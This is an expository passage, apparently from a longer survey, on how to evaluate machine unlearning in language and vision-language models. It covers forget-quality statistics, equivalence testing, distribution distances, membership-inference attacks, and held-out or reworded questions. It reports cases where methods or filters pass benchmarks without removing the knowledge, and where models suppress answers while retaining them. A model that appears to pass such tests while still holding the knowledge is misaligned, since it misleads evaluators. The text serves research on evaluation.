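Some evidence suggests that the totals conceal drift. Khan and colleagues asked the models questions that none of them had trained on and counted how often each unlearned model gave the same answer as the reference. Models with lower forget-set accuracy agreed with the reference less often, even among the 170 healthier models. Many of these 170 had moved closer to the reference's total on the forgotten questions but further from its answers on other questions.

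### The truth ratio and forget quality

A model can stop giving an answer and still consider it far more probable than the alternatives. Accuracy doesn't register this, so Maini and colleagues work with probabilities. For each question they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form. For Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one wrong answer ends in "Romance" instead. The *truth ratio* is then

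truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrase)^(1/length)

where P is the probability the model gives to an answer after reading the question, and length is the number of tokens. Taking the root stops long answers from scoring low merely for being long. A ratio well below 1 means that the model favours the truth. The paraphrase replaces the stored answer because training on one exact wording inflates that wording's probability. Maini and colleagues use a ratio because two references with different random seeds may give quite different absolute probabilities to the same answer.

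Each model now has one ratio per forget-set question. To compare the two collections, Maini and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which finds the point where the two cumulative distributions lie farthest apart:

KS distance = maximum over t of |share of unlearned model's ratios ≤ t − share of reference's ratios ≤ t|

The test's p-value is the probability of getting a distance at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this *forget quality* and interpret a high value as strong forgetting. When they compared a model trained on all the data with a reference model trained without the data on 20 of the authors, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Later papers usually report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, which is −18.6 for this result and zero for a perfect score.

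Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show that forget quality depends heavily on the wording of the answers used to compute it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the invented authors and used gradient ascent to remove two of them. Forget quality improved substantially, from −20.73 to −5.03, but when they asked about the parents of one deleted author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model still reproduced the stored answer word for word, saying that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, forget quality fell from −5.03 to −31.05.

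The exact size of that last number is doubtful, though its direction isn't. Two authors provide 40 questions, and with 40 values per model an exact KS test can't return a log p-value below about −22.7, so the calculation presumably differed. Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to catch models that have lost the exact wording but still give the fact a higher probability than false alternatives. This model kept the exact wording, but the paraphrases no longer revealed that it had.

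A score of −5.03 still clearly fails the benchmark's own standard, since it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001. The danger is greater for researchers who use forget quality to rank methods or decide when to stop unlearning. Calculating forget quality with both wordings would have caught this case. Cho and colleagues object that deleted content can return in many other forms, so a longer list of fixed answers is only a partial remedy.

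The KS test is also limited because it pools the questions. If an unlearned model strongly favours the true answer on ten questions and the reference does so by luck on ten others, the two collections of ratios can be identical.

### Why a high p-value doesn't show equivalence

Suppose the KS distance between an unlearned model and its reference is 0.2. Whether this is statistically significant depends on the number of questions. With n questions per model, the usual large-sample approximation puts the threshold for significance at the 5% level at

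1.358 × √(2/n)

With 40 questions, the threshold for significance is about 0.30, so a distance of 0.2 isn't significant (p ≈ 0.40). With 400, the threshold is about 0.10, and the same distance is highly significant (p ≈ 0.0000002). TOFU's smallest and largest forget sets have 40 and 400 questions, so a method could leave the same distance in both cases but pass when it deletes two authors and fail when it deletes 20.

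A high p-value means only that the test didn't detect a difference. It isn't evidence that the models are equivalent, and the easiest way to get one is to ask fewer questions. A tester who wants to claim equivalence has to start by assuming that the models differ and then show that they don't, so that asking too few questions makes the claim harder to support.

An equivalence test does this with a margin, the largest difference that the tester is prepared to ignore. The noise floor is a natural basis for one. The procedure is as follows:

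1. Train several references and measure the distances between them on the forget-set questions.
2. Set the margin near the upper end of those distances, before looking at any unlearned model.
3. Measure the difference between the unlearned model and the references, with a confidence interval.
4. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If the whole interval lies outside, report a difference. Otherwise report that the test was inconclusive.

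For example, suppose that references differ from one another by up to 4 percentage points in accuracy, so the margin is 4 points either way. The average reference answers 80% of the forget-set questions correctly, and the unlearned model answers 82%. With 100 questions, a 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +11 points. (A 90% interval corresponds to testing each side of the margin at 5%.) An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, which the tester might mistake for success, but the equivalence test is inconclusive because the interval extends beyond the margin. With 2,500 questions, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points and fits inside the margin.

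Most forget sets have far fewer questions than that. The calculation treats the two models' answers as independent, but both models answer the same questions, so a paired analysis would usually need fewer questions. Writing many questions about the same fact helps less than one might expect, because a model that has retained the fact will tend to get all of them right.

A margin much narrower than the noise floor would be unreasonable, because even a reference model retrained with a new seed would fail. A wider margin is defensible if the tester can explain why the extra difference is harmless, but its justification is then a judgment about acceptable risk rather than the noise floor.

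### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Cho and colleagues measured a noise floor for a distance of their own, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE). It needs no list of correct answers. For each question the tester samples answers from both models, 100 from each in their experiments, and calculates how probable each answer is under the model that produced it and under the other one:

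FADE = average over the reference's answers of log(P_reference ÷ P_unlearned) + average over the unlearned model's answers of log(P_unlearned ÷ P_reference)

If the models behave identically, both averages are zero. The first grows when the unlearned model assigns low probability to the reference's typical answers. The second grows when the unlearned model produces answers that the reference would almost never give.

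One question asks for the profession of an invented author's father. Three reference models that had never seen the answer guessed in similar ways. They gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%, and "a professional videographer" about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. The unlearned models behaved very differently. One, trained with gradient ascent, repeated the word "narratives". Another, trained to prefer refusals, often replied that its understanding didn't cover the subject, and gave "a professional videographer" a probability below one in a million.

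None of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tested on TOFU brought FADE close to the distance between references. Two of them, including gradient ascent, increased FADE as unlearning went on. A method based on an inverted hinge loss reached nearly ideal forget quality when the model had to forget 20 authors, and it scored well on general usefulness. But the model's most likely reply to the question about the father was "the" repeated over and over. This didn't lower its forget quality, because the KS test doesn't use the text the model generates.

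A large FADE shows that two models differ but not how. It can come from remembered facts, refusals or gibberish, so alone it isn't evidence of residual influence. A small FADE doesn't rule out residual influence either. Suppose the unlearned model gives the deleted answer once in 100 attempts, while the reference would give it once in a million. This adds only about 0.09 to the second average, whereas the difference between the references above on the videographer (30% versus 0.2%) adds about 1.6. The occasional disclosure would fall within the noise floor, and more than a third of samples of 100 answers wouldn't include it.

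The Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the influence of such extreme ratios by comparing each model with the average of the two. If p and q are the models' predicted probabilities and m is (p + q)/2, then

JS = ½ × average under p of log(p/m) + ½ × average under q of log(q/m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from zero for identical predictions to log 2, about 0.69, for predictions with nothing in common. If one model gives an answer a probability of 70% and the other gives it 90%, and only one other answer is possible, the divergence is about 0.03. For BakLLaVA, most of the unlearned models that Khan and colleagues tested fell between 0.011 and 0.03, which makes them hard to rank. Because the divergence is bounded, it can't distinguish a very unlikely answer from a practically impossible one, which matters if an attacker can query the model thousands of times.

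### Activation distance

Two models can give the same answers for different internal reasons. *Activation distance* compares the numbers that the models compute on the way to an answer:

AD = average over forget-set questions of ‖a(unlearned) − a(reference)‖

Here a is the output of the language model's second-to-last layer, averaged over every position in the prompt, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The measure requires access to both models' internals. It has no natural unit, so a value means little until the tester compares it with another distance. It also counts internal changes that don't affect any answer.

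Across all 234 unlearned models, AD and the Jensen–Shannon divergence both tended to rise with D, but this relationship disappeared among the 170 that kept their retain-set accuracy. The two measures therefore mostly distinguished models that had kept this accuracy from those that had lost it, and measuring the accuracy directly takes much less computation.

Within the same 170 models, lower forget-set accuracy went with a larger activation distance. Khan and colleagues caution that this may not mean methods suppress answers by making the model less like the reference internally, because activation distance also grows with the size of the edit. A method that changes the original model more will tend both to lower forget-set accuracy and to move the activations farther, whatever the direction. Among models unlearned at the same learning rate, the relationship held at the middle rate but was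 not statistically significant at the other two.

### The do-nothing baseline

The distance between the original model and the reference is the *do-nothing baseline*, and it is often small. If an unlearned model is farther from the reference than this, unlearning has made the match worse.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, Wichert and Sikdar (2024) found that when the forget set is picked at random, as is usual, the unlearned model almost always resembles the original. A good match with the retrained model may therefore mean only that the method changed very little. When they instead chose to forget training examples that strongly influenced the model, the unlearned models differed significantly from the retrained ones.

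Khan and colleagues compared each of the 170 healthier models with its own starting point:

| Distance to the reference | Models closer than the original | Models not closer |
|---|---|---|
| Forget and retain accuracy (D) | 132 | 38 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 65 | 105 |
| Activation distance | 11 | 159 |

Unlearning moved scores closer to the reference's for 78% of the models, but moved activations farther from the reference's for 94%. The activations of the other 11 models came at most 2.2% closer, while those of the typical model ended 13% to 31% farther away, depending on the setting. This is good evidence that a model can reach the reference's scores without becoming the same model.

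The result is weaker evidence that the methods move the model in a harmful direction. An internal state consists of thousands of numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions, an arbitrary direction is nearly at right angles to the direction of any particular target. By Pythagoras's theorem, an edit in such a direction would leave the model 12% farther from the reference if it were half as long as the original gap, and 31% farther if it were 85% as long. The observed figures fall almost exactly in this range. The methods may have just missed the direction toward the reference, which is how Khan and colleagues interpret the result.

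Having only one reference is a problem here too. If a second reference, trained with a new seed, lay 30% farther from the first than the original model does, most of the 159 would be within the noise floor. The experiment can't rule this out.

Cho and colleagues report both baselines in an experiment on an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5. They trained it on pictures in 50 artistic styles and applied four unlearning methods to remove one painter's style at a time. The standard test for this task asks an image classifier how often pictures requested in that style no longer show it. The results for Monet were:

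| Model | Pictures not recognized as Monet | FADE to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (do-nothing baseline) | 0% | 84.4 |
| Another reference with a new seed (noise floor) | 100% | 0.27 |
| Unlearned with EDiff | 99% | 334.7 |
| Unlearned with ESD | 100% | 180.9 |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 74% | 214.6 |
| Unlearned with SHS | 77% | 171.6 |

EDiff and ESD did as well as retraining when scored by the classifier, but all four methods left the model at least twice as far from the reference, measured by FADE, as it had been at the start. This may be because reference models trained without any Monets still produced pictures in a definite style of their own when asked for a Monet, and the style was similar across seeds, while EDiff and ESD produced pictures with hardly any style. Cho and colleagues point out that an outsider could use this lack of style to tell which painter the developer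 had removed.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The reference models were trained without Picasso and Van Gogh as well as Monet, so they aren't exact references for removing one painter. Exact likelihoods also take too much computation for this kind of generator, so Cho and colleagues estimated them from how well each model removes added noise from a picture. Neither weakness seems likely to explain a difference between 0.27 and 171.6.

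### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing whether an example was in a model's training data. Testers like it because it corresponds to a real privacy threat, and because an attack on a correctly unlearned model should do no better on the forget set than on examples the model never saw.

MUSE's privacy-leakage score uses an attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks at how improbable the model finds the least expected words of a text. Lee and colleagues calculate the chance that a random forgotten article looks less familiar to the model than a random article it never trained on. This quantity, the AUC, should be near 0.5 after proper deletion. They then compare it with the reference's:

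PrivLeak = (AUC(unlearned) − AUC(reference)) ÷ AUC(reference)

Dividing by the reference's AUC accounts for differences between the two groups of articles that are unrelated to training. For the news articles, the reference's AUC was 0.47. The original model recognized nearly every forgotten article, so its AUC was almost zero and its score was −99.8%. A negative score means that the forgotten articles still look familiar to the model, and a positive score means that they look suspiciously unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues count any score between −5% and 5% as a success.

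A broken model can come very close to passing. Gradient ascent scored 5.2% on the news articles, the best of the eight methods and barely outside the band, although the same model scored 0 on the retained articles too. When a model assigns equally low probability to every text, the attack has no difference to detect.

Khan and colleagues used a simpler attack on their vision-language models. They trained a classifier to separate forget-set questions from unseen ones by the model's confidence, and measured how far its accuracy departed from chance. This score had little correlation with D, the distance from the reference (−0.14, with a confidence interval that included zero), and the sign of the correlation changed between settings. For BakLLaVA on MMBench, the score was higher on the reference (0.19) than on the original model (0.01). If a lower score means better forgetting, the original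 model, which was trained on the forget set, would rank above the reference, which never saw it.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) explain how this can happen in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. Attacks classify some examples as training data whether or not the model was trained on them. If more of these examples land in the forget set than in the comparison set, even a retrained model appears to leak. They therefore average an attack's advantage over every way of dividing the data, so that each example is in the forget set as often as in the comparison set. An attack's bias toward an example then helps it in half the divisions and hurts it in the other half. They prove that any attack has an average advantage of exactly zero against retraining. Since running every division is impractical, they also offer an approximation that needs less computation.

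Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, use a related measure to find a minimum value for the ε in the formal definition of unlearning. They score how unfamiliar a forgotten text looks compared with texts the model never saw, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is neutral. They then take the logarithm of the ratio between the average scores of the reference and unlearned models. If the reference models average 0.5 and the unlearned models 0.4, the logarithm is about 0.22, so ε must be at least 0.22, apart from sampling error. Even if the result is zero, another measure could still show a larger ε.

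The choice of attack matters just as much. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes population attacks, which test whether forgotten examples differ as a group from unseen ones, from attacks on individual examples. MUSE and the vision-language experiment both use population attacks. These apply one standard of familiarity to every example, although an easy sentence scores as familiar on any model and an odd one scores as unfamiliar even on a model trained on it.

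Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, argue for setting a separate standard for each example. Their attack, U-LiRA, uses many additional models to learn how confident a model typically is about a given example when it has unlearned that example and when it never saw it. It then determines which of the two cases better explains the confidence of the model under test. U-LiRA beat a population attack by a large margin against every unlearning method they tried, so the weaker attack had overstated the privacy of all of them. They also measured the risk to each example before and after unlearning, because unlearning can leave some examples more exposed, and an average can hide this if the risk to others falls.

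The weak correlation with D therefore applies to one population attack, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, and a per-example attack on the same models might have tracked the reference better. Per-example attacks are hard to run because they require training many models. Hayes and colleagues used 256 trained models even for their baseline without any unlearning, half to build the attack and half to test it. Maini and colleagues rejected a similar proposal as infeasible for large language models because it called for more than 500 copies.

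## Writing paraphrased and held-out questions

Most of the scores in the previous section came from questions that the unlearning methods had trained on. A method that trains a model not to answer "Who wrote *The Shining*?" may change its response to that sentence and little else. To check for this, the tester needs *held-out questions*, which are questions about the forgotten material that played no part in unlearning or in tuning the method.

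### Types of question, from near to far

Held-out questions can be close to the unlearning data or far from it. The table below is for a hypothetical unlearning run that trained on the question "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and, for a model that accepts images, on one photograph of Stephen King. The unlearned model fails a question if it answers correctly and the reference model does not.

| Type of question | Example | What a failure shows |
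|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | "Name the author of *The Shining*." | The method changed the response to one wording |
| Changed format or option order | The same question with four names to choose from | The method changed one form of output, such as a full sentence or a particular letter |
| Alias | "What has Stephen Edwin King written?" | The change depends on one version of the name |
| Unseen fact about the same subject | "Who is Stephen King married to?" | The method removed single answers and left other knowledge of the subject in place |
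| Several steps of inference | "Who wrote the book whose main character is Jack Torrance?" | The model can still reach the fact by a route that the unlearning run did not cover |
| New image of the same subject | A different photograph of King | The method cut the link between one picture and the answer, and the model still recognizes the man |

A failure near the top most undermines a claim of deletion, since an ordinary user could find it by accident, but a pass there is weak evidence about the rows below. The order is only rough, because a second photograph from the same session may be almost identical to the first, while a new fact may share nothing with the old one except the name.

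Unseen facts are easy to test when the forget set consists of documents. The method trains on the text, and the tester can ask about anything in it. When the forget set consists of question-answer pairs, the tester has to withhold some of them from the unlearning run and leave them out of the reference's training as well. A failure then shows that unlearning did not spread beyond the examples the method received. That is a fair criticism of a method meant to remove a whole subject, but less fair for one that promises only to delete the listed examples. (Skills that the forget set taught need held-out tasks rather than held-out facts.)

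For a question with several steps, the tester should record which step depends on the forget set. The example above requires the model to identify the novel from the character, then the author from the novel. If only the fact needed for the second step was in the forget set, a correct answer suggests that this fact survived unlearning. If retained documents contain both facts, the reference model will probably answer correctly too, and the question can't reveal residual influence.

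### Splitting and checking the questions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the material before unlearning. For unseen facts, sort by fact rather than by question, so that every wording of a test fact stays on the test side.
2. Keep the test questions out of every decision about the method, including its learning rate and when to stop.
3. Check that each reworded question still has the same answer.
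4. Put the new questions to the original model and the reference, and confirm that the memorization gap is still there.

Sorting by question is risky because question collections often contain duplicates. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) found many duplicated and reworded questions in one part of RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. After filtering the questions and keeping at most ten per person, they had 1,702 left. A random split of the unfiltered collection would put rewordings of the same question on both sides.

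The second step matters because tuning can change which method does better. Chew and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, KL Min and RMU, on LLaVA-1.5-7B at two learning rates. RMU did clearly better at the lower rate, where KL Min seemed to have no effect, but KL Min did much better at the higher rate. A researcher who chose the learning rate by looking at the test questions could therefore make either method look better.

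Even a small edit can change a question's meaning. Thaker, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2" in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024). If a question asks which option is *not* a bacterium, the new option may be correct, so they removed 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT". Reordering the options can also break a question, for example when one option reads "both A and B". A reliable check is to give the reworded question and the source document to someone who has not seen the stored answer, and discard the question if their answer differs from it.

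The fourth step repeats the entry test on the reworded questions. Unless the original model and the reference model clearly differ on them, the questions can't show whether unlearning worked, because a model that had forgotten nothing would also match the reference.

### What happened when the answer options moved

Khan and colleagues ran this check on their multiple-choice questions. They shifted each question's options by one and by two places, and also reversed them, which usually gave the correct answer a new letter without changing the content. They also ran the check on LLaVA models they had trained with shuffled options.

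| Model and questions | Gap, original order | Gap, new order |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Qwen, MMBench | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LLaVA with shuffled training, MMBench | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| LLaVA with shuffled training, ScienceQA | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With ordinary training, reordering the options shrank the accuracy gap between the original and reference models from 0.18–0.21 to 0.05–0.11 for LLaVA and BakLLaVA. The gap shrank because the original models did worse. LLaVA's accuracy on the forgotten MMBench questions fell from 0.99 to 0.88, while the reference's hardly changed. Much of what the original model had memorized was apparently which letter to give for a particular order of options. None of these four pairs would pass the entry test on the new order, and a gap of 0.05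 on 100 questions is about one standard error.

Khan and colleagues took the questions each model missed in the original order and counted how many it answered correctly in every new order. Under ordinary training, the unlearned models did this about as often as the references, and the researchers report no sign of hidden knowledge. This is weak evidence of deletion because there was so little for the reordered questions to reveal.

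They therefore retrained LLaVA's original and reference models on four rotations of every question's options, and cut the number of passes to a quarter so that each question still came up about eight times. They used the reversed order as the held-out version, since it is never a rotation when a question has three or more options. The gap now stayed almost the same after reordering, at 0.14 for both collections.

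Unlearning these models gave a different result. Of the ScienceQA questions they had seemingly forgotten, the unlearned models answered 25% correctly in every new order, against 6% for the reference. At the two higher learning rates, the figure ranged from 7% to 38% and exceeded the reference's for every method. The effect did not appear on MMBench, where the rates were 9% for the unlearned models and 7% for the reference. Khan and colleagues conclude that unlearning can suppress an answer in its original format without removing the knowledge behind it.

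The ScienceQA result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The reference missed only 18 of the 100 questions, so its 6% is a single question. The 95% confidence interval for one in 18 is about 0.1% to 27%. LLaVA's unlearned models had already recovered 23% on ScienceQA before the shuffled training. The contrast with the reference then grew mainly because the reference's count fell from about four questions out of 23 to one out of 18.

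The two rates also cover different questions. The reference missed 18 questions because general ability and the retained data didn't let it answer them in that order. An unlearned model also misses many questions that the reference can answer, because unlearning often lowers accuracy too far. If it gets one of those right in a new order, that is consistent with deletion, since the reference can answer it too. A fairer comparison would use only questions that the reference misses in every order, and measure how often the unlearned models get them right. The MMBench result suggests that the mismatch in questions doesn't always create a difference, but it could on ScienceQA. The experiment also used only one type of model and one random seed.

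### New images and new wording in GEMMU

GEMMU, the benchmark by Chew and colleagues, changes both the image and the question, whereas reordering the options changes neither. Its concepts are people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and each concept belongs entirely to the forget side or the retain side. Every concept has five images for unlearning and ten others for testing. The test questions are also reworded. For example, one version asks in which country you can find Berlin Cathedral, and another asks what country it is located in and offers different wrong answers.

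Chew and colleagues choose each method's settings and stopping point using only the five training images per concept. They keep the settings for which the average score on retained concepts most exceeds the average score on forgotten ones. This keeps the ten test images out of tuning, but it may favour settings that fit the training images too closely. A third group of images, used only for tuning, would avoid that problem, and the researchers recommend one for benchmarks with more than five training images per concept.

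They found that testing on the training examples makes unlearning look better than it is in two ways. In a representative run, accuracy on forgotten concepts was lower on the training examples than on the test examples, so the method seemed to remove more than it had. Accuracy on retained concepts was higher on the training examples, so the method also seemed to do less harm than it had. The gap was larger for questions with an image than for text-only questions.

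Chew and colleagues reviewed eight earlier multimodal benchmarks and found that none properly separates training from test examples on both sides. Three do so in part, and the other five report scores on the same examples used in the unlearning run. Chew and colleagues accept that testing on the same examples may be adequate when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number or a password. A landmark is different because it can appear from another angle, against another background or in another style.

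A gap between training and test examples shows that unlearning did not fully carry over, but in GEMMU the cause could be either the new image or the new wording. A tester could separate the two by asking four versions of each question: old image with old wording, old image with new wording, new image with old wording, and new image with new wording. Running all four on the original model as well would help check whether the test images are easier or harder to recognize.

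GEMMU has no retrained reference, so the train-test gap is evidence only about how far unlearning generalizes. It doesn't measure how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the residual influence of the forgotten data.

### Benchmarks that researchers can pass by fitting the questions

A hidden set of questions also guards against methods that succeed by exploiting how a benchmark is built. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers on language-model unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated with separate questions about forgotten and retained material. Just two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31%. Because many results depend on a few public question sets, a flaw in one can affect a good part of the field.

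TOFU's questions are easy to pass because nearly every question-answer pair contains the full name of the invented author. Thaker and colleagues left the original model unchanged and added a filter that searches the question and the model's reply for the name of any forgotten author and, if it finds one, substitutes a refusal. The filter blocked every forgotten pair when the forget set held 2 or 10 authors. With 20 authors it blocked 99.7%, missing one pair that contained only a surname. It did not change any answers about the retained authors.

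Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the filter would fail a comparison with the reference, which guesses rather than refuses. The filter would also fail an alias question, so a tester would need only one such question to detect it.

Thaker and colleagues' WMDP example arose by accident. A method called ECO trains a classifier to recognize questions about forgotten material and scrambles those questions before they reach the model. In the first version of the ECO paper, the developers trained this classifier on the benchmark's own test questions. The testing software puts a line naming the subject before every question, and the names of harmless subjects often include the word "college". The classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, it sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, worse than guessing.

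Thaker and colleagues then trained a classifier on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half. With the classifier, the model's accuracy on the held-out biology questions was 31.7%, compared with 63.7% for the base model. WMDP's own unlearning method scored about the same, 31.2%, on the full set. When they instead trained the classifier on the scientific articles that WMDP supplies for unlearning, the classifier itself did no better than chance, presumably because articles look very different from exam questions. Holding out a random half of the questions is therefore a weak safeguard, because both halves share a format. The researchers recommend that benchmark designers hold back questions in formats that developers have not seen.

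Questions that combine forgotten and retained material expose another weakness. Thaker and colleagues asked for the names of two TOFU authors in one prompt, Nikolai Abilov from the forget set and Adwoa Ampomah from the retain set. A retrained model gave a wrong answer about Abilov and named Ampomah correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors declined the whole prompt, so it also withheld Ampomah's name, which deletion would have left available. The ECO filter let both correct names through, including Abilov's, which the retrained model had failed to give.

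Across many such pairs, models unlearned with either method answered the retained half much worse than when the same question stood alone. Gradient ascent was steadier, although it started from a lower score. Hu and colleagues built combined questions for four benchmarks and reached a similar result, with simple methods such as gradient ascent often matching newer ones. They also point out that some questions belong to neither the forgotten nor the retained material. For example, botulinum toxin can be used as a weapon, but a patient may reasonably ask whether Botox helps with migraines. With a retrained reference model, the tester would not have to decide how a model that has forgotten bioweapons should reply.

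Swapping in "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong answer option tests whether the model kept the knowledge it was meant to retain. The swap should not change accuracy on harmless biology questions. For a model unlearned with WMDP's method, accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by nearly 30 points on college biology. The base model generally did better after the swap. Without that comparison, the drop might have meant only that the altered questions were harder.

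### Questions built from the original model's knowledge

Writing good questions by hand takes a long time, and a fixed list soon becomes public. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate them from the original model instead. They ask it about a subject such as Stephen King and break its replies into triplets like (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). They then ask about the names that came up, and so on, following fewer new names at each step to keep the number of questions manageable. This produces a knowledge graph, a network of names connected by facts.

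A one-step question uses a single connection in the graph, and a three-step question follows a path of three connections. The original model also judges whether two names are aliases and whether a fact belongs to the material to be unlearned. For the people in RWKU, the graph had about 58 names after one step outward and 141 after three, and each person took between 228 and 1,942 calls to the model. The procedure reproduced about 78% of RWKU's questions and 66% of TOFU's without using the existing benchmarks' questions.

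Shah and colleagues tested 12 ways of making Llama-3.1-8B forget people from RWKU, one of which used only an instruction in the prompt. They asked only questions that the original model could answer.

| Steps in the question | Original model | Average after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Two | 97.2% | 27.0% |
| Three | 84.1% | 33.9% |

Accuracy was higher on three-step questions than on one-step questions for all 12 unlearning methods, although the original model scored lower on the three-step questions. Replacing an intermediate name with an alias raised the two-step average by another 2.4 points, while the original model's score barely changed. These results suggest that a method's score on direct questions substantially overstates how much knowledge it has blocked.

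The researchers suggest that unlearning on direct questions might disrupt the model's middle layers but leave it able to answer two-step questions using earlier and later ones. They decoded the model's internal states while it processed a direct question about the author of *The Shining* and another that reached the novel through Jack Torrance. For the direct question, the model identified the author mostly in its middle layers. For the two-step question, it identified the novel in the early layers and the author in later ones. This comparison of decoded states is not enough to show that the later layers cause the failures.

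Shah and colleagues report no retrained reference for these scores, and the rise from 20.1% to 33.9% could have another cause. A longer question contains more clues, some of them from material the model is supposed to keep. Under their scheme, for example, the model should still know that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining*. A model never trained on the documents about King might still connect the character with the author through film reviews, and its score might also rise with the number of steps.

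This would be fairly easy to test with invented people, because Shah and colleagues also applied their procedure to TOFU, where retraining is feasible. A tester could build the graph from the original model, ask the reference model the same questions, and compare the two models at one, two and three steps. The procedure is less useful for obscure technical knowledge, because the original model gives inconsistent answers, which makes the graph unreliable.

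### Counting the best of many rewordings

A model may fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another, so some researchers score the most revealing wording. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version. They wrote 100 forget-set questions about lesser-known history, including the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas, and had several language models produce 15 rewordings of each. They asked each rewording once alone and once after three questions about retained material, for a total of 30 attempts per fact. They used different rewordings for unlearning and testing.

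This raised the unlearned models' accuracy on the forget set by as much as 29 points compared with asking a single question. On RWKU, with nine rewordings per question, the increase was between 6 and 28 points. Testing with a single question therefore underestimates what a determined user could extract.

However, the original model's score on the history questions also rose, by 31 points to 76%. Some of that is knowledge that one wording failed to bring out, but some may be luck, because a model with 30 attempts has 30 chances to guess. The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the attempts are independent. If a model has probability p of answering one wording correctly, its chance of at least one success in k wordings is

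1 − (1 − p)^k

A reference model that guesses right 6% of the time has a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of answering correctly at least once in ten wordings. An unlearned model with a best-of-ten score of 46% therefore scores no higher than a model that never saw the forget set. The tester must compute the best-of-ten score for both models, using the same wordings and the same marking rule.

A model's replies to real rewordings of a question are not independent. The reference's best-of-ten score stays at 6% if it gives the same reply to every rewording, and rises to 46% if it guesses independently each time. The actual score between those figures depends on the model and the questions, so the formula can't replace running the reference.

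More wordings help only up to a point. The next table compares the 6% reference with an unlearned model that answers each wording correctly 20% of the time, with attempts treated as independent.

| Wordings per question | Reference | Unlearned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 14 points |
| 5 | 27% | 67% | 41 points |
| 10 | 46% | 89% | 43 points |
| 30 | 84% | 99.9% | 16 points |

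With 30 wordings, both models succeed on almost every question and the difference between them shrinks. The tester should fix the number of wordings in advance and report the average over all of them alongside the best result. A tester who keeps writing new versions until one works has to give the reference model as many attempts.

Singh and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess. This helps a lot, but a reference model with a 1% chance of answering each version correctly would still get at least one version right on 26% of the questions if the 30 attempts were independent. Their own unlearning method scored 0% on the history questions. It trains the model to reply "No idea" to the forgotten questions, so the score is good evidence that the refusal holds up under rewording, but it doesn't show that the facts are gone.

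The opposite rule counts a success only when the model answers every version correctly, which makes lucky guesses rare. Random guessing among four options has a one in 64 chance of being right in all three new orders. Khan and colleagues used this rule for their reordered questions. It will miss knowledge that comes out only under some wordings, so the best-of-many score is better for estimating what a persistent user might extract, while the every-version score is better for measuring what the model can reliably answer.

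The choice of questions can also introduce selection bias. Suppose a tester keeps only the questions that the original model answered correctly and the reference answered wrongly, hoping to isolate what the original learned from the forget set. The reference then scores zero on those questions by construction, and a single lucky guess by the unlearned model looks like residual influence. The tester can avoid this by choosing the questions with one reference and scoring them against another, trained with a different random seed. Shah and colleagues filter questions using only the original model. This causes less bias but doesn't eliminate it, because an unlearned model starts from the original's parameters and may repeat its lucky guesses, whereas a reference makes its own. Including a question only if the original model answers several wordings of it correctly would remove most of the original's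 lucky guesses.

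## Testing with text alone and with images alone

A tester can identify a person to a vision-language model by name, by portrait, or by both. Unlearning may change the model's answers to one kind of input but not to another, so testing a model that accepts images takes more than new wordings and new facts. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) gives AI-generated faces to TOFU's invented authors. A model trained on both the pictures and the written profile of an author such as Carmen Montenegro could then give her genre in response to either her name or her portrait.

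### Where a model can hold a fact

*MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design of these models. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, a projector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. A question without a picture goes straight to the language model.

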